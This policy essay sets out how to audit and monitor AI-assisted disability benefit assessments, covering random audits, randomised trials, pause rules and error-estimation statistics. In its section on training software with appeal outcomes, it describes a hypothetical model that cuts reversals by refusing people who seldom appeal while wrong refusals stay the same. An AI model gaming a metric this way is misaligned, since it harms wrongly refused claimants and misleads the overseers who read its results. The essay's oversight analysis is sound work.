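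The program has two weaknesses that a disability audit should avoid. Investigators check only the reason the state gave for denying a claim, so they can find it wrong without establishing that the person was entitled to a payment. They also completed about half of the denied cases in the 2024 results without interviewing the claimant. That may be enough to check wages, but if a PIP assessor never asked about rest, the recording will not include it, and only Ruth can supply the missing fact. PIP reviewers should interview at least some of the people in the sample.

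Claimants will be reluctant to take part if they could lose their benefit as a result. The agency could promise to pay arrears to anyone it finds was underpaid and not to reclaim past overpayments, as the Netherlands did when it rechecked its WIA benefits. This costs money, but without it the agency would learn little about awards that are too generous.

### Introducing the software at random

Even a good audit cannot show that software caused an error rate to change. If the best-run offices adopt a tool first, their reports will look better than other offices' reports whatever the tool does. Assigning the tool at random avoids this, because any other differences between the groups with and without it are then due to chance.

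*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reviews trials of this kind, including some that randomise each decision and "stepped-wedge" trials, in which groups start using the tool one after another. Randomising each case requires the fewest files, but assessors may carry habits from AI-assisted cases into the others. For example, if AI drafts always have a heading for pain, assessors may start asking everyone about pain. Randomising whole offices avoids this but requires a bigger sample, because cases from the same office tend to resemble each other.

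To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 13% to 16%, auditors would have to re-examine about 2,200 decisions made with the tool and 2,200 made without it. If they took 50 files from each office, and errors within an office were only slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.02), they would need nearly twice as many.

Appeals would be a poor substitute for the audit in such a trial, because the software can change who appeals. Suppose 130 of every 1,000 people refused under the old process actually qualify, and 20% of them appeal, making 26 appeals. With the software, 160 of every 1,000 people refused qualify, but the refusal letters are so convincing that only 15% of those 160 people appeal, making 24 appeals. Wrongly refused people file fewer appeals even though a larger share of refusals are wrong.

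The audit should also count errors per 1,000 claimants, not just per 1,000 refusals. Suppose the old process refuses 500 of every 1,000 claimants and the new one refuses 600. If 13% of refusals are wrong under both, the error rate per refusal stays the same, even though the new process wrongly refuses 78 people instead of 65.

Governments can run such trials. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports on a tool for deciding where in Switzerland to place refugees. The system randomised each case when an officer entered it, and put 1,025 cases in each group. This took from January 2020 to June 2023, and a language model would probably be out of date by the end of a trial that long. The researchers could also observe the outcome for everyone, which was whether the person found work. In a benefit trial, the outcome is whether the decision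 was correct, and someone has to review each file to establish that.

A smaller precedent comes from the American food benefit SNAP. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate.

Withholding a useful tool from a control group can be unethical, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethics and regulation may restrict such groups in medicine. The objection is weaker for benefits, since the control group gets the assessment that everyone gets now. Before the trial, the agency can have the software write drafts that nobody uses and compare them with the recordings. If the drafts often omit decisive details, the tool should not go to trial.

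### Finding shared causes and pausing the software

Auditors should regularly group coded reversals by software version, health condition, PIP activity and failed step. They should investigate if, for example, 12 of 60 reversals involving one version concern rest after walking, compared with three of 60 for the previous version.

Some clusters will appear by chance. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that testing 100 independent groups, each with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Auditors should therefore check a suspected fault in new files, including ones nobody appealed. If they examine 200 files and find no case of the fault, it probably affects fewer than 1.5% of files. If they find ten, it affects about 5%, and the agency can start looking for the other people affected.

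The agency should decide before launch what will make it stop using the tool, because once the tool is saving money there will always be a reason to wait. The rule could have two parts:

- If a fault affects every case of the same kind, such as a program that never reads the last page of the questionnaire, staff stop using the tool for those cases as soon as someone confirms it.
- If a fault varies from case to case, they stop when a new random sample shows that it changes the award in more than, say, 2% of files.

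Someone with no responsibility for output targets should have the power to apply the rule. A tribunal ruling that casts doubt on how the software works should also require a written decision, within a fixed time, either to stop using it or to continue and publish the reasons. In Australia, the tribunal president's duty to report systemic problems could trigger this. Pausing makes people wait longer, so the agency should keep the previous version ready to use. It should also reopen the affected decisions that nobody appealed.

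### Estimating the errors that both checks missed

An audit and an appeal can each miss an error. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many errors both missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers also use it to estimate how many defects remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

Suppose auditors re-examine 1,000 refusals and find 120 wrong ones. Appeals lead to the reversal of 40 of the same 1,000 refusals, and 30 of those are among the auditors' 120. The auditors thus found 30 of the 40 errors that appeals revealed, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all the other errors, the total is 120 ÷ 0.75 = 160. The usual formula includes a small correction:

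Estimated total = (121 × 41) ÷ 31 − 1 = 159

The two checks together found 130 different errors, so by this estimate 29 remain undiscovered. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 24 in either direction.

The method assumes that an error found by one check is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is rarely true of benefit decisions, because some errors, such as an ignored hospital letter, are easy for both the claimant and the auditor to spot. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Errors that neither check can find do not affect the estimate. If another 50 people were wrongly refused because nobody asked about rest and they did not know it mattered, the true total would be about 210, but the formula would still give 159.

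Doubtful reversals, by contrast, inflate the estimate. Ecologists face the same problem when a laboratory misreads a DNA sample and records a "ghost" animal that can never be caught again. If the ten reversals that auditors did not confirm reflect generous tribunals rather than errors, the estimate falls to 120, which leaves no undiscovered errors. The estimate therefore depends heavily on ten disputed cases. Agarwal and colleagues consider the method useless for content moderation for similar reasons. In a benefit audit, its result can be a warning sign that reviewers are missing errors, but it should not replace the audit's own error rate.

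### Monitoring during the wait for appeals

In Britain, a typical reconsideration takes six weeks and an average appeal takes 37, so together they take about 43 weeks, not counting the time a claimant takes to request each one. DWP cleared 240,000 new PIP claims in the quarter to April 2026. At that pace, it would clear nearly 800,000 in 43 weeks, about 670,000 of them after an assessment if the usual share held. If a software update caused one extra wrongful refusal in every 100 assessments, it would affect about 6,700 people before an appeal against the first of those refusals would typically end.

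The pace was slower in 2024–25. DWP's *The journey time distributions of Personal Independence Payment (PIP) new claims* (2026) counts 766,900 clearances that year, or about 630,000 over 43 weeks at the same rate.

A monthly random audit is much faster. Auditors can track its results with a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running total of excess errors. Suppose they check 200 files a month and normally find 26 errors (13%). To allow for chance, they count only errors above 29 as excess. Each month they add the number above 29 or subtract the number below it, never letting the total fall below zero, and they investigate when it passes 15. If an update raises the error rate to 18%, they will find about 36 errors a month, so the total will rise by about seven each month and pass 15 in the third.

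With a threshold of ten, they would typically notice in the second month but would have about four times as many false alarms. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for medical software. A separate chart for each large group of claimants is also useful, because a tool can get worse for people with mental illness while the average stays the same. *KAISEN* (2026) tried this with differences in error between groups of patients, and calls the work an initial probe.

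Such monitoring is still unusual even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release.

Reversals can also show early that an agency has missed an error target it set in advance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that there are at least as many errors as genuine reversals, even while other appeals are pending. Suppose an agency promises that no more than 5% of 300,000 refusals will be wrong, which allows 15,000 errors. Once there are more than 15,000 genuine reversals, it has missed the target, whatever happens in the remaining cases.

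If 19,500 refusals (6.5%) are eventually reversed, the agency has missed its target of at most 15,000 wrong refusals, unless more than 23% of the reversals were not real errors. However, the paper counts a reversal only if the reviewer had the same evidence as the first decision-maker. DWP coded 56% of its 2023 reversals as "same facts". At that rate, only about 10,900 of the 19,500 would count, too few to show a breach. An agency and its critics could reach opposite conclusions from the same appeals, so the agency should decide which reversals count when it sets the target. Fewer than 15,000 reversals would not prove that the agency had met the target, because most people do not appeal.

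### When the overturn rate becomes a target

Managers who have to reduce the overturn rate can do so most easily by conceding strong appeals before the hearing, which at least gets those claimants some money.

An agency can also lower its overturn rate by discouraging strong appeals, which doesn't correct any assessments. Suppose 100 people would appeal, 70 of them with winning cases. The agency sends them all an accurate letter stressing that a tribunal can also reduce an award. If the letter puts off 40 people with winning cases and five with losing ones, the tribunal hears 55 appeals and overturns 30. The overturn rate falls from 70% to about 55%, and 40 people lose benefits they were entitled to.

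An agency that decides the first review itself can also lower its overturn rate by rejecting more challenges. Agarwal and colleagues warn that in content moderation, a platform that grants fewer appeals appears more accurate without correcting any mistakes. They also criticise platforms that define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned, which has the same flaw as DWP's 3% figure.

It would be better to judge the agency by the random audit's error rate in both directions, and to publish the number of people at each stage, including those who gave up. Surveying a sample of those who gave up would show whether letters or delays had led them to do so. Audit results can become targets too, as Ho and colleagues found at the US veterans' board. The auditors should therefore answer to someone outside the agency, and none should be on loan from the companies whose reports they check.

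### Training software on appeal outcomes

Reversals seem useful as training data because each comes with a corrected answer. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working video moderation system that learns from labels corrected on appeal. Its operators also check samples of the labels that the software assigned without human help, which gives them some evidence about undisputed cases.

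Without that second source, software trained to avoid reversals can learn to refuse people who seldom appeal. For example, two groups of claimants might each receive 1,000 refusals, 130 of them wrong. If, as with the two towns earlier, 40% of the wrongly refused people appeal in group A and 5% in group B, and the tribunal reverses 90% of the wrong refusals it hears, the training data will contain 47 reversals from group A and six from group B.

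A new version could improve its results by refusing fewer qualifying people in group A and more in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals, old version | 130 | 130 | 260 |
| Reversed on appeal | 47 | 6 | 53 |
| Wrong refusals, new version | 30 | 230 | 260 |
| Reversed on appeal | 11 | 10 | 21 |

Reversals fall by 60%, but the number of wrong refusals stays the same. If the agency retrained the software on the new appeals, the data would seem to confirm that the change had worked.

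A strict rule would be even worse. Suppose the software refuses a claim whenever it predicts less than a 5% chance of a reversal. In group A, it would refuse people with less than a 14% chance of qualifying. In group B, it would refuse everyone, because even someone who certainly qualified would have only a 4.5% chance of appealing and winning (5% × 90%).

The software could infer who was likely to appeal from their age, address or health condition, or from whether an adviser had helped with the form, without knowing which group they belonged to. Appeal rates do differ between groups. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of a reformed algorithm for valuing homes in Chicago for property tax, found that owners of expensive homes appealed more often and won more often. Appeals were rarer in neighbourhoods with more minority residents, though people there who did appeal got somewhat larger reductions.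 But the appeals did not undo the reform's gains in fairness, so unequal appeal rates do not always decide the overall result. The danger is greater when the software learns from the appeals.

One remedy is to give more weight to reversals from people who seldom appeal. In the example, each reversal would count 2.5 times in group A and 20 times in group B, and both groups would appear to have about 117 errors. But group B's figure is based on six reversals, so one more or fewer would change it by 20. The agency would also need to know how often wrongly refused people in each group appeal, which it can learn only from an audit.

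Weighting doesn't work for people who never appeal. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives precise estimates only if everyone has some chance of being observed and the recorded data explain who is observed. Otherwise, it can generally give only a range.

Labels from the random audit are better because they include people who did not appeal, but they are still opinions. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological patients, experts judged how patients might have recovered when nobody could observe their real recovery. The researchers evaluated their model on these patients separately from those with a known outcome. An agency could likewise evaluate its assessment tool separately on files where its reviewers disagree.

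Tribunal decisions are also limited as training data because the likely result of an appeal may not be the right one. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) acknowledges this limit, though it trains models to predict the results of external insurance appeals. A model trained on Dutch childcare appeals decided before October 2019 would have learned the all-or-nothing rule, because the courts were still upholding it.

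It is safest to use appeals to find faults, and to use audited cases to train and test the software. Developers should exclude the chance of an appeal from the software's objective. Before each release, they should compare wrong refusals between groups with high and low appeal rates.

### Reviewers' time and privacy

Reviewers are the main expense. Suppose the agency audits 1,000 refusals and 1,000 awards a year, two people spend four hours each on every file, and a third settles one file in five. That takes 17,600 hours, or about 11 full-time staff, to check one in every thousand of the roughly 2 million assessments that DWP commissions each year. A trial with 4,400 files would cost more than twice as much. American states review more unemployment cases than this. They sampled about 24,000 denials and nearly as many payments for the 2024 results, but many of these cases depend on wage records,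 which are quicker to check than a disability.

Reviewing PIP files takes up time that qualified health professionals could spend clearing claims. An agency could save some of that time by having a second language model compare each transcript with the report and flag possible omissions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a similar arrangement in radiology, where a language model extracts diagnoses from written reports to check an imaging tool. It warns that the checking model can be wrong too. Both models might overlook the same detail, so people would still have to read a random sample of the files the second model didn't flag.

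The audit also requires the agency to keep very private material for longer. PIP recordings include people describing incontinence, abuse and suicidal thoughts. Reviewers could work on a secure system that prevents copying, with names stored separately. The agency could delete the recording after the appeal and audit but keep the reason codes. People who opt out of recording should form a separate category in the results, since their assessments may differ.

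Removing personal details protects claimants but can hide discrimination. NELP notes that measuring improper unemployment denials by race, ethnicity or language would require states to collect more data. An agency that wants to know whether its software treats a minority worse must record which claimants belong to that minority, and keep that information from the software and the assessors.

Logging every edit also monitors the assessors. If managers used the logs to rank staff by speed, assessors would have a reason to approve drafts without reading them, and the agency would lose the human check the logs were supposed to measure.
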